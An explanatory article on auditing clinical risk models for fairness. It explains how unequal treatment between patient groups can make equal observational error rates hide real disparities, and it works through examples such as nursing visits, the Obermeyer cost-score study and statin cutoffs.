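# Fairness metrics for clinical risk models when treatment and data differ between groups

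## Risk models, fairness metrics and the outcome without treatment

A clinical risk model estimates a patient's chance of a bad outcome, such as a stroke, a death in hospital or an unplanned return after discharge. Some models are short point scores, and others are machine-learning models that draw on the whole health record. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites an estimate that 65% of US hospitals used such tools in 2023. A fairness metric compares a model's performance across patient groups defined by a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age band. Most fairness metrics measure performance against recorded outcomes, which depend partly on what clinicians did for each patient.

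Suppose a hospital wants to reduce readmissions within 30 days of discharge. In the last days of each stay, a model produces a readmission score for discharge planners and case managers. Patients with high scores get nursing visits at home, an early primary-care appointment and help with medication. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, describe this workflow and the consequences of each kind of error. A high-risk patient whom the model misses goes home without support, and an infection or medication problem can go unchecked. A low-risk patient whom the model flags uses scarce nursing time. After a year, an analyst at the hospital audits the model by comparing its flags with the recorded readmissions in each group. The error rates are the same in every group, so the hospital concludes that the model is fair.

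That conclusion may be wrong. If the nursing visits work, they kept some high-risk patients from returning to the hospital, and in the record those patients look the same as patients who were never at high risk. If one group received more visits, its recorded outcomes differ more from what would have happened without them. The hospital uses the model to find patients who would return without help, and equal error rates measured against the recorded outcomes do not show that the model finds these patients equally well in every group.

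### From a score to an error rate

The model's output, or score, is a probability between 0 and 1. The hospital picks a cutoff and flags every patient whose score exceeds it (S = 1 if flagged, S = 0 if not). A lower cutoff flags more of the patients who will return, but also more of those who will not. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) leaves the choice of cutoff to the user, who can repeat the fairness check at each cutoff of interest. Clinicians still decide who receives visits, so a flagged patient may get none and an unflagged patient may get some.

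The standard metrics are all calculated from one table, which counts patients by whether they were flagged and by their recorded outcome (Y = 1 if the patient returned, Y = 0 if not). The counts here are invented, with 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Returned, flagged | Returned, not flagged | Did not return, flagged | Did not return, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 150 | 50 | 80 | 720 |
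| Group 2 | 300 | 100 | 60 | 540 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flagged. It is 80 out of 800 in Group 1 and 60 out of 600 in Group 2, or 10% in both. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model missed. It is 50 out of 200 in Group 1 and 100 out of 400 in Group 2, or 25% in both. A model satisfies *equalized odds* when both rates match across groups, and this one does.

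*Predictive parity* requires that the same share of flagged patients in each group go on to have the outcome. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Here the model does not meet this requirement, because 150 of the 230 flagged patients in Group 1 returned (65%), compared with 300 of 360 in Group 2 (83%).

*Calibration* concerns the score itself. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) explains to clinicians that a predicted risk of 30% should mean that the event happens about 30% of the time. Equal calibration requires this within every group. The table omits the scores, but the flag can serve as a crude score with two values. Patients with the same value should then return at the same rate in every group, but the rates in the two groups are 65% and 83% among flagged patients, and 6% and 16% among the rest.

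A model with equal PPV generally cannot have equal error rates when p, the share of the group with the outcome, differs between groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* using the relation FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR), so the conflict does not come from the invented counts. Calibration conflicts with equal error rates in a similar way, and Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) conclude in *What is Fair?* that researchers have to choose the criterion that suits their setting.

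Wastvedt and colleagues choose equalized odds for models that guide treatment because clinicians want a model that identifies the patients who need treatment and leaves out those who do not, and equalized odds requires it to do both equally well for every group. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, add an argument based on who gets treated. It assumes that staff act only on the flag and on other information that, among patients with the same need, is unrelated to the flag or to group. Under this assumption, equal error rates with respect to need guarantee that patients with the same need have the same chance of treatment in each group. Predictive parity does not guarantee this. The assumption is strong, since staff usually have wide latitude in how they use a score, but Mishler and colleagues point out that the disparity can still be small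 if it nearly holds. The argument also depends on error rates with respect to need, which the recorded outcome does not measure.

### Two outcomes, of which one is ever seen

Write D = 1 for a patient who received the treatment and D = 0 for one who did not. Each patient then has two *potential outcomes*. Y0 is what would happen without the treatment, and Y1 is what would happen with it. The recorded outcome is Y1 for treated patients and Y0 for untreated ones:

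Y = D × Y1 + (1 − D) × Y0

No one observes the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A larger dataset does not remove it, because one of the two outcomes is missing for every added patient too.

Effective treatment can make the recorded outcome a misleading check on a model's predictions. If a flagged patient gets the nursing visits and stays home, the record shows S = 1 and Y = 0, which counts as a false positive. But without the visits, this patient might have been back within a week, in which case Y0 = 1 and the flag was right. Another patient may not be flagged but get the visits anyway because a doctor is worried, and also stay home. The record then shows S = 0 and Y = 0, which counts as a correct negative. If this patient would have returned without the visits, the model missed someone who needed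 help.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, trace the trouble to a mix-up between two questions. A check against recorded outcomes measures how well a model predicts what happens under past treatment decisions. A clinician deciding whether to treat wants to know what will happen under the decision now on the table, and the natural baseline is usually no treatment. The remedy is to put Y0 where the standard definitions have Y. For a group a, this gives the counterfactual error rates:

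- cFPR = P(S = 1 | Y0 = 0, A = a), the chance of a flag for a patient in the group who would do well untreated
- cFNR = P(S = 0 | Y0 = 1, A = a), the chance of no flag for a patient in the group who would do badly untreated

The same rates computed with Y are the observational error rates. Counterfactual equalized odds holds when cFPR and cFNR each match across groups.

The definitions above change only the patient's treatment and keep the patient's group the same. "Counterfactual fairness" also refers to a different line of work, in which researchers consider what a model would have predicted had the patient belonged to another race or sex. Wastvedt and colleagues chose not to use this approach, partly because its causal assumptions are hard to establish for socially constructed characteristics. Coston and colleagues object that it can do harm. For example, a girl at high risk of failing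 an exam because her teachers neglected her might be rated low-risk when assessed "as if she had been male", and so lose the tutoring she needs.

An audit based on observational error rates can be wrong in either direction. It gives a *false pass* when the observational rates fall within tolerance but the error rates on the relevant outcome differ between groups, and a *false alarm* when the observational rates differ but the error rates on the relevant outcome are equal. Roy and colleagues list three possible explanations for a clean audit result. There may be no disparity, the audit may have examined features unrelated to the disparity, or the group may have had too few patients for the audit to detect a real gap. A false pass caused by treatment is a fourth explanation, and a larger sample would not reveal it.

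### What can differ between groups

Treatment rates can differ between groups. Coston and colleagues illustrate this with a school that uses a model to predict which students will fail an exam. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose, using numbers that are not in the original, that there are 100 boys and 100 girls, that 40 of each would fail without a tutor, and that the model flags exactly those 80 students. Tutors then reach 20 of the 40 flagged boys, who pass. The record now contains 80 boys who passed, 20 of them flagged, for a false positive rate of 25%. None of the girls who passed were flagged, so their rate is 0%. An audit against recorded outcomes would therefore find the model biased against boys, even though it correctly predicted how every student would do without a tutor.

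Even when groups have equal access to treatment, a comparison between them can be distorted if the treatment works better in one group. In Coston and colleagues' second classroom, boys and girls are equally likely to get the tutor, but the tutor is effective only with boys. Tutoring 20 at-risk students of each sex gives the same 25% and 0% as before. Similarly, a hospital could divide its nursing visits evenly between groups and still get a distorted comparison if the visits do little for patients who do not speak the nurse's language. Checking treatment rates by group is a sensible first step for an auditor, but equal rates do not rule out this distortion.

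The same distortion can affect calibration. Neher and Wolfson note that a model that is well calibrated for untreated patients appears to overestimate a subgroup's risk when that subgroup systematically receives an effective treatment, because the treatment lowers the subgroup's recorded outcome rate. Coston and colleagues found what looks like a real case outside medicine, in more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The treatment was an investigation of the family, and the outcome was another referral within six months. They trained a model to predict the risk of re-referral without an investigation. The model seemed poorly calibrated by race when they compared its predictions with recorded outcomes, but after they corrected for the effect of investigations, it was well calibrated for both Black and white cases. They explain that investigations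 lowered the risk of re-referral and were more likely in cases involving Black families.

This is good evidence, though not proof, that the apparent disparity was a false alarm. The correction assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the screeners' decisions and the untreated outcome, and no one can test that assumption from the data alone. The apparent disparity was in calibration. Observed true and false positive rates were balanced by race in the same data, so the case does not show that equalized odds can mislead.

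Finally, groups can differ in how often their outcomes are recorded. A treated patient has a recorded outcome, even if it is the wrong one for judging the model, but an untested patient may have none, or may be counted as healthy because no diagnosis was recorded. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) examines what happens when doctors are less likely to test and diagnose one group at the same stage of disease. A model that predicts recorded diagnoses then gives priority to the group that doctors test more. Such gaps are often related to social inequality. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that patients from low-income backgrounds have more missing measurements, partly because of unequal access to care.

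### The central claim

Wastvedt and colleagues write that a model used to guide treatment should predict patients' outcomes without that treatment, but the data mix treated and untreated outcomes. If some groups get the treatment more often, or benefit more from it, the mismatch is worse for those groups. A fairness measurement that does not account for this "could falsely ascribe fairness to a model that in fact discriminates".

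A model can falsely pass a fairness check, but this claim leaves open how often that happens among the models hospitals use. Mishler and colleagues constructed a simulated example in which, whenever tutoring has any effect, a model with equal observational error rates misses a larger share of the minority students who need a tutor than of the majority students who do. Coston and colleagues proved that observational equalized odds implies counterfactual equalized odds only if a particular balance condition holds. They see little reason to expect it to hold where treatment decisions differ between groups at equal risk.

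In their toolkit paper *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) credit Wastvedt and colleagues with the warning that a metric can fail when it ignores a mismatch between groups' representation in treatment and "data availability between groups". This goes beyond the 2023 paper, in which every patient has a recorded outcome but some of those outcomes occurred under treatment. Souligne and Subbian also describe the 2023 framework as estimating outcomes under "alternative demographic conditions", which is close to the approach Wastvedt and colleagues set aside. The wider warning is still correct, because a group that doctors test less has fewer recorded cases for a model to miss. An auditor who corrects for treatment but not for testing can therefore pass a model that works poorly for untested patients.

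## Choosing the outcome to judge the model against

Before calculating error rates, an auditor has to choose the outcome to compare the model's predictions with. This means choosing an event, such as a readmission, a diagnosis or a hospital bill, and the treatment under which to measure it. If either choice is wrong, an unfair model can pass the audit.

### A score that was accurate about cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a badly chosen outcome. It examines a commercial score that US health systems use to pick patients for care-management programs, which provide dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified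 for the program. The hospital referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all insured. The score did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked calibration against cost would have passed the model. At the median score, subsequent annual spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

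The results were very different when the model was checked against illness. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores. Their average blood sugar, measured as glycated hemoglobin, was 0.6 percentage points higher. In other research, a gap of that size corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

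The two results are consistent because spending measures the care patients get, not the care they need. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The likely reasons include transport, work, child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Because of the overall cost gap, a model that predicts spending accurately will rate Black patients as healthier than equally ill white patients.

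To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a program in which healthier white patients above the cutoff gave up their places to sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the same data, changing only the outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores.

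Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on an outcome that combined cost with chronic conditions. This change removed more than four-fifths of the bias by one measure.

Illness is a better outcome than cost here, but it is imperfect because the count of chronic conditions relies on diagnoses. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap is wider than the one in the study. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, consider a stand-in outcome that depends on the patient's true health and, at equal health, does not differ by group. They show that if the model's calibration differs between groups on such a stand-in, it must also differ on true health. The reverse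 does not follow without further assumptions, because a noisy stand-in can hide a real difference. A failed check against such a stand-in is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. Cost does not meet the second condition, since it differs by race among equally ill patients.

### Four versions of the same event

Even if the auditor chooses readmission as the outcome, the record shows only the readmissions that happened under the care each patient received. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, defines *target specification bias* as a mismatch between the outcome that decision makers want to predict and the one that developers use instead. It usually arises because clinicians are asking about a scenario that did not take place.

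Tal's main example is a neural network from the mid-1990s, trained on records from Pittsburgh-area hospitals, that associated asthma with a low risk of dying from pneumonia. The association was real, because patients with asthma got aggressive care that brought their death rate below that of other patients. But the network was meant to help decide who needed a hospital bed, and a doctor who trusted its prediction would have sent patients with asthma home. Better data would not have helped, because the records were correct. Tal applies the same reasoning to diagnosis. A doctor deciding whom to refer for a test wants to know what the test would show if every patient had timely access to it, but the records contain only the diagnoses that someone made.

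In Tal's account, clinicians want to predict outcomes in a world where all patients receive the same treatment. This goal does not determine which treatment that should be. The table shows the possible choices for the nursing visit example from the first section, in which each patient belongs to one of four types.

| Type of patient | Without visits (Y0) | With visits (Y1) | At risk if untreated? | At risk if treated? | Benefits? |
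|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays home either way | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Helped by the visits | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmed by the visits | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Returns either way | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

*The recorded outcome* is Y0 for some patients and Y1 for others. It is suitable for forecasting how many beds a hospital will need next month if care continues as before, but not for deciding whether to start treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of QRISK3, a model that doctors in the United Kingdom use to decide who should take statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). Its developers ignored the statins that patients started during follow-up, so a patient may have a low predicted risk because similar patients took the drug.

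*The untreated outcome* suits the statin decision, because a patient whose risk is low without the drug does not need it. It is a poor fit for choosing between bypass surgery and stents when a patient's arteries need one or the other, because the decision is only about which procedure to use.

*The outcome under treatment* can help a surgeon decide against an operation that the patient would probably not survive. It is useless for allocating nursing visits, since a patient whom the visits would keep at home has Y1 = 0, the same as a patient who never needed them. Predictions of this outcome can also mislead when the data include only treated patients. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, was developed on patients whom surgeons had already judged suitable and operated on, so its predictions may not hold for others. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of models for patients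 on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. All 58 studies included only patients who had received this treatment, yet 11 explicitly aimed to inform the decision to start it.

*The benefit from treatment* is the difference between the first two columns of the table. It suits a program with few places, which should go to the patients who would benefit most. It is not enough to help a frail patient decide whether to have an arduous treatment. Lowering the risk of death from 90% to 80% is the same benefit as lowering it from 12% to 2%, but patients might reasonably choose differently in the two cases. Benefit is also the hardest outcome to audit against, because no patient's record shows both Y0 and Y1.

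### The case for the untreated outcome

The untreated outcome best matches the purpose of a model meant to find patients who need help. An auditor can also observe it in every untreated patient, but has to correct for how these patients differ from treated ones. If the hospital improves its visits, Y1 and the benefit would both change, but the untreated outcome would stay the same.

One objection to auditing against Y0 is that the patients at highest risk may not be the ones treatment helps most. A patient with advanced heart failure may return to the hospital whatever the nurses do, and the audit still counts a flag for this patient as correct. Coston and colleagues accept this point and say they designed their metrics for settings where clinicians want to treat the riskiest patients. They say the method can be adapted to settings where clinicians want to treat the patients who would benefit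 most from treatment.

Two further points weaken the objection. If the treatment never causes the bad outcome, everyone who benefits would have had that outcome without treatment (Y0 = 1), so a model that overlooks untreated need will tend to overlook potential benefit too. And if the treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, ranking patients by untreated risk is the same as ranking them by benefit. For example, if treatment cuts risk by a quarter, it lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and an 8% risk by 2. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) assume a constant proportional reduction for statins in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*.

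It is much less safe for nursing visits. If the visits halve the risk in one group and barely change it in another, a model with equal counterfactual error rates will still leave the second group worse off. The treatment causes this serious inequity, and a different score would not make the visits work better. The auditor should report the effect of treatment in each group alongside the error rates.

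Another objection is that no patient would ever face "no treatment" as the model defines it. The auditor can answer this by defining D = 0 realistically. For the readmission model, it means discharge with the hospital's usual instructions and prescriptions but without the nursing visits. Coston and colleagues allow any baseline under which it makes sense to assess risk. The definition also needs a time span. A patient's ten-year risk if they do not start a statin today differs from their risk if they never start one, because many patients who decline the drug now will take it later. If a standard treatment reaches practically everyone, the data include almost no untreated patients, and the auditor has to choose a baseline that some patients received.

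### When a guideline fixes the cutoff

The statin decision raises a separate problem, which concerns the metric. US guidelines advise doctors to consider a statin when a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event exceeds 7.5%. A cutoff like this reflects a balance of benefit and harm. Write b for the gain from treating a patient who would otherwise have the event, and h for the loss from treating one who would not. Treatment is then worthwhile when the risk exceeds

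h / (h + b)

At a cutoff of 7.5%, the gain is about 12 times the loss. If b and h are the same in every group and the model is calibrated in each group, the best cutoff is also the same in every group.

Equal cutoffs can produce very unequal error rates. In an invented example, a model gives every patient the correct risk without treatment, either 5% or 10%, and doctors treat only the patients at 10%.

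| | Patients at 5% risk | Patients at 10% risk | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 800 (40 would have an event) | 200 (20 would have an event) | 40 of 60, or 67% | 180 of 940, or 19% |
| Group 2 | 200 (10 would have an event) | 800 (80 would have an event) | 10 of 90, or 11% | 720 of 910, or 79% |

The model misses 67% of future events in Group 1 and 11% in Group 2, although patients with the same risk get the same treatment. This difference arises because more patients in Group 2 are at high risk. To close the gap, doctors would have to treat some patients in Group 1 whose risk is too low to justify the drug, or withhold the drug from some patients in Group 2 who should have it.

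Pfohl and colleagues tested whether this problem matters in practice. They compared ordinary models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with models trained to equalize performance across groups or to improve it in the worst-served group. The groups were defined by race, ethnicity and sex, and by conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. They scored each model by its *net benefit*, which is the share of all patients it correctly flags, minus the share it wrongly flags multiplied by t / (1 − t), where t is the risk cutoff. At a cutoff of 7.5%, that multiplier is about 0.08. Fairness training typically gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen cutoff.

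This is a strong argument against reading every gap in error rates as bias, but it depends on two assumptions that matter here. Pfohl and colleagues assume that errors in the recorded outcomes do not differ between groups, and that limited resources do not restrict the choice of cutoff. If one group took more statins during follow-up, its recorded events would understate its untreated risk, and decisions based on a model calibrated to those events would undertreat that group. An auditor who chooses calibration over equalized odds therefore still needs the untreated outcome. Nursing visits have no guideline cutoff and the number of nurses is limited, so the statin result does not settle which metric to use for them. An auditor should still compare how risk is distributed in each group before attributing a gap in error rates to the model.

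### Changing the treatment or changing the patient

The other line of work on "counterfactual fairness" builds on a definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Researchers in this line imagine changing the patient's race or sex instead of the treatment.

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, explain how this works for a clinical model. The analyst starts with a causal model of how group membership affects everything in the health record. For a given patient, the analyst infers the background characteristics that the record does not show, switches the patient's group, and works out how the rest of the record would have changed. The risk model then scores the altered record. Writing S(a) for the flag the patient would get as a member of group a, and x for the patient's actual record, the definition requires

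P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

for any other group a′.

A model can satisfy Kusner's definition and fail counterfactual equalized odds, or the reverse. Suppose a model uses a single blood marker that group membership does not affect, but that predicts readmission well in one group and badly in another. Switching a patient's group would leave the score unchanged, so the model would satisfy Kusner's definition while missing more of the patients in need in the second group. Now suppose that poor housing raises the risk of readmission and that one group has worse housing because of discrimination. A model that correctly accounts for this risk would give some patients a lower score if they had belonged to the other group, so it would violate Kusner's definition even if it identified patients in need equally well in both groups.

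Kusner's definition is unsuited to testing whether treatment has distorted an audit, because it refers to neither the treatment nor the untreated outcome. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues also acknowledge that the definition generally cannot be verified reliably from observational data alone. Mishler and colleagues note that satisfying it usually means giving up most of the information that goes into a risk assessment, such as a patient's history.

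### Judging decisions instead of scores

Some researchers argue that fairness should be judged by treatment decisions and their effects rather than by the risk score. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument using UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the probability that a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. If the risk is 2% or more, it recommends taking a urine sample by catheter, which is uncomfortable. The original version used race as a predictor. A 2022 version replaced race with the duration of the fever and any history of infection, which made detection of infections significantly more equal between Black and nonblack children.

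The researchers then modeled what would happen to the children after each recommendation, including antibiotics and resistant infections, and gave each result a value based on its cost in dollars. The new version added a recommendation for a catheter for 27 Black children and dropped it for 7. But the average value of the outcomes barely changed, falling from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on their scale, and the change in the gap between groups was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes.

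The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The estimated gap fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068, and the counts of changed recommendations cover only 292 children. A dollar-based scale also gives little weight to pain. The general point is still right, since a change in the score matters to patients only if it changes their care and that care affects their health. But a gap in outcomes doesn't show whether the score, the clinicians or the treatment caused it. Auditing the score against the untreated outcome isolates the part the model's developers can fix, and a hospital that can also audit its decisions should do both.

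*Principal fairness*, which Imai and Jiang introduced, is a criterion for the decisions. It requires that patients with the same pair of potential outcomes have the same chance of treatment in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y0, Y1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y0, Y1)

Each pair corresponds to one row of the table of patient types. Patients whom the visits would help may have a higher chance of getting them than patients who would return with or without visits, but within each row the chance must not depend on race or sex.

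*Causal Fairness Assessment of Treatment Allocation with Electronic Health Records* (Zhang, Richter and colleagues, 2022) applied this to the choice between bypass surgery and stents for coronary artery disease. Stents took the place of "no treatment", so Y0 was the outcome with stents. Women were 4.4% to 7.7% less likely than men to get bypass surgery in two of the four types, and Black patients were 5.4% to 8.7% less likely than others to get it in three. The results were similar when the researchers left out insurance and neighborhood deprivation.

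These estimates require more assumptions than an audit against Y0 alone, because no one knows which type any patient belongs to. Imai and Jiang assumed that treatment never makes the outcome worse. Zhang and colleagues considered this unrealistic in medicine, and assumed instead that a patient's two potential outcomes are independent given the recorded characteristics, X. The probability that bypass surgery would help a patient where stents would not is then P(Y0 = 1 | X) × P(Y1 = 0 | X). This assumption can't be tested either, and it is hard to believe where the record is incomplete, because a patient with unrecorded frailty, for example, will tend to do badly after either procedure.

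If treatment always prevents the bad outcome, Y1 is 0 for everyone, so the untreated outcome, Y0, alone determines a patient's type. Principal fairness then requires that patients with the same need have the same chance of treatment in each group. The bypass study suggests that real treatment decisions can fall short of this standard. Treatment decisions also affect the recorded outcomes that hospitals use to audit their models.

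## How unequal treatment lets an unfair model pass

The auditor calculates the model's miss rate from the patients who returned, so it leaves out patients whose return the nursing visits prevented. Among patients who would return without the visits, the visits may prevent a larger share of returns in one group than in another. The recorded miss rates can then match even though the model misses a larger share of these patients in one group.

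### Need, opportunity and intervention strength

Mishler and colleagues describe this distortion with three rates, each defined within a group:

- The *need rate*, P(Y0 = 1), is the share of patients who would have the bad outcome without treatment. These are the patients in need.
- The *opportunity rate*, o = P(D = 1 | Y0 = 1), is the share of patients in need who get the treatment.
- The *intervention strength*, z = P(Y1 = 0 | Y0 = 1), is the share of patients in need whom the treatment would save.

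A short formula links these rates to the error in the audit under three assumptions. First, treatment never harms, so anyone who would do well without it also does well with it. Second, patients in need who get the treatment are no more or less likely to benefit from it than those who don't get it would be, so treatment saves a share o × z of all patients in need. Third, the flag depends only on the patient's group and recorded outcome, so within each group the model flags saved patients at the same rate as patients who never needed help.

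Now take all the patients in need in one group. A share o × z did well because of the treatment. The record counts them as Y = 0, and the model flags them at the recorded false positive rate (FPR). The rest had the bad outcome, and the model flags them at the recorded true positive rate (TPR), which is 1 − FNR. The share of all patients in need whom the model flags is therefore

cTPR = (1 − o × z) × TPR + o × z × FPR

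or, rearranged,

cTPR = TPR − (TPR − FPR) × o × z

The auditor measures TPR, and the last term is the error. The error grows as more patients receive the treatment and are saved by it. It also grows with TPR − FPR, so the better a model predicts recorded outcomes, the more the audit overstates the model's ability to find patients in need. The false positive rate needs no correction under these assumptions (cFPR = FPR), because every patient who would do well untreated has Y = 0.

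### The same audit result, 236 and 132 patients

Mishler and colleagues used an example about school tutoring, in which the minority group has the greater need and is more likely to get a tutor. The table applies their rates to nursing visits, with 1,000 patients in each group. It sets the intervention strength, which they let vary, to 0.5 in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in need | 400 | 200 |
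| In need and visited (o = 0.6 and 0.4) | 240 | 80 |
| Saved by the visits (z = 0.5) | 120 | 40 |
| Recorded readmissions | 280 | 160 |
| Flagged, among recorded readmissions | 224 (80%) | 128 (80%) |
| Flagged, among saved patients | 12 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Flagged, among all patients in need | 236 of 400 (59%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |

The auditor sees a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. The false positive rate is also the same, at 10% (72 of 720 patients in Group 1 and 84 of 840 in Group 2). The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, but this is a false pass because the model misses 41% of the patients in need in Group 1 and 34% in Group 2. The model serves Group 1 worse, and Group 1 is the group that got more help in the past.

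The gap between the groups is 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.4) × z, or 14 percentage points times the intervention strength. If the visits do nothing, there is no gap. If they always work, the model finds 38% of the patients in need in Group 1 and 52% in Group 2. The need rate is not in the formula because it affects the number of patients the model misses, but not the share.

Mishler and colleagues also consider what happens if staff start treating exactly the patients the model flags. In the table, the number of patients in need who get visits would fall from 240 to 236 in Group 1 and rise from 80 to 132 in Group 2. Mishler and colleagues conclude that the model harms the minority group whenever the intervention strength is above 0.5. If visits always worked, the number of Group 1 patients in need who get visits would fall from 240 to 152.

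Part of that drop occurs because the program would make fewer visits. In the set-up, staff had also been treating some patients who did not need it, 30% of such patients in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2. At a strength of 0.5, following the flags would cut total visits from 420 to 296 in Group 1 and from 240 to 212 in Group 2. But Group 2 patients in need gain even though their group gets fewer visits, so the smaller program does not explain why only Group 1 loses.

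### A treatment that works better in one group

The opportunity rate and the intervention strength enter the formula only as a product, so a difference between groups in either one can create a gap. Suppose the visits reach half of the patients in need in both groups, but save 80% of those they reach in one group and 20% in the other. With the same recorded rates as before, the model finds 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 52% of the patients in need in the first group and 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 73% in the second. This 21-point gap is three times the one in the table, even though both groups had equal access to the visits.

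Differences in o and z can also cancel out. If one group has o = 0.6 and z = 0.4 and the other has o = 0.4 and z = 0.6, the model finds 63% of the patients in need in each group. The audit then correctly shows that the groups are equal, but it still overstates how many of these patients the model finds.

A hospital may be able to estimate the product without knowing either part. If treatment never harms, then

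o × z = 1 − (recorded outcome rate) / (need rate)

If the return rate in Group 1 fell from 40% before the visits began to 28% afterward, the visits kept 30% of the patients in need from returning. If the rate in Group 2 fell from 20% to 16%, they kept 20% from returning. These estimates are right only if nothing else changed the return rates, so comparing them gives a rough warning sign. This comparison is still more informative than comparing treatment rates, which don't measure whether the treatment worked.

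There is some evidence that opportunity rates differ between groups of patients. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) estimated these rates for Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using US records that include more than 7 million confirmed cases. They studied eligible outpatients, defined need as dying without the drug, and used records from before the drug was available to estimate the untreated risk. They found that among patients in need, Black patients were less likely to get Paxlovid than white or Asian patients.

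The finding depends on assuming a limit to how strongly unrecorded factors affected treatment, and without that limit the data supported no conclusion. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who would die untreated may have a somewhat different chance of treatment from those who would survive. The gap between Black and white patients holds if these chances differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and the gap between Black and Asian patients holds up to 1.21. Having diabetes changed a patient's chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09, so an unrecorded influence only slightly stronger than diabetes could account for the gap between Black and white patients.

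### Which group loses

If intervention strength were equal in both groups, the formula would imply that a model with equal recorded error rates misses a larger share of white than Black patients who need Paxlovid, because white patients in need got the drug more often. This assumes that the model flags patients saved by the drug as rarely as patients who were never at risk.

Mishler and colleagues say this assumption would hold, for example, for a model that predicts the recorded outcome very well. That accuracy is hard to achieve when the model scores patients before anyone decides on treatment, because a patient who will avoid returning thanks to the visits may look just like one who will get no visits and return.

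The assumption is easy to relax. Let q be the share of saved patients whom the model flagged. As long as treatment never harms,

cTPR = TPR − (TPR − q) × o × z

The earlier formula is the special case in which q equals FPR. The audit overstates the share of patients in need whom the model finds if q is lower than TPR, and understates it if q is higher. The auditor cannot look up q because the saved patients are mixed in with everyone else who did not return.

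The value of q is high when clinicians treat the patients at highest risk and the model's score tracks untreated risk. Treatment then prevents events mostly among high-scored patients, so the events that remain on record come disproportionately from patients with lower scores. This pattern is realistic, since hospitals often use a fixed rule to decide who gets help to prevent readmission, such as a score above 10 on the LACE index, as Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*.

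In the extreme case, nurses visit only flagged patients, so every saved patient had a flag and q is 1. This example uses the need rates, opportunity rates and intervention strength from the table, and assumes the auditor finds a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups. The false positive rate must be higher than before because every saved patient with a flag counts as a false positive in the record.

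| | Group 1 (more treated) | Group 2 (less treated) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded true positive rate | 224 of 280 (80%) | 128 of 160 (80%) |
| Recorded false positive rate | 216 of 720 (30%) | 252 of 840 (30%) |
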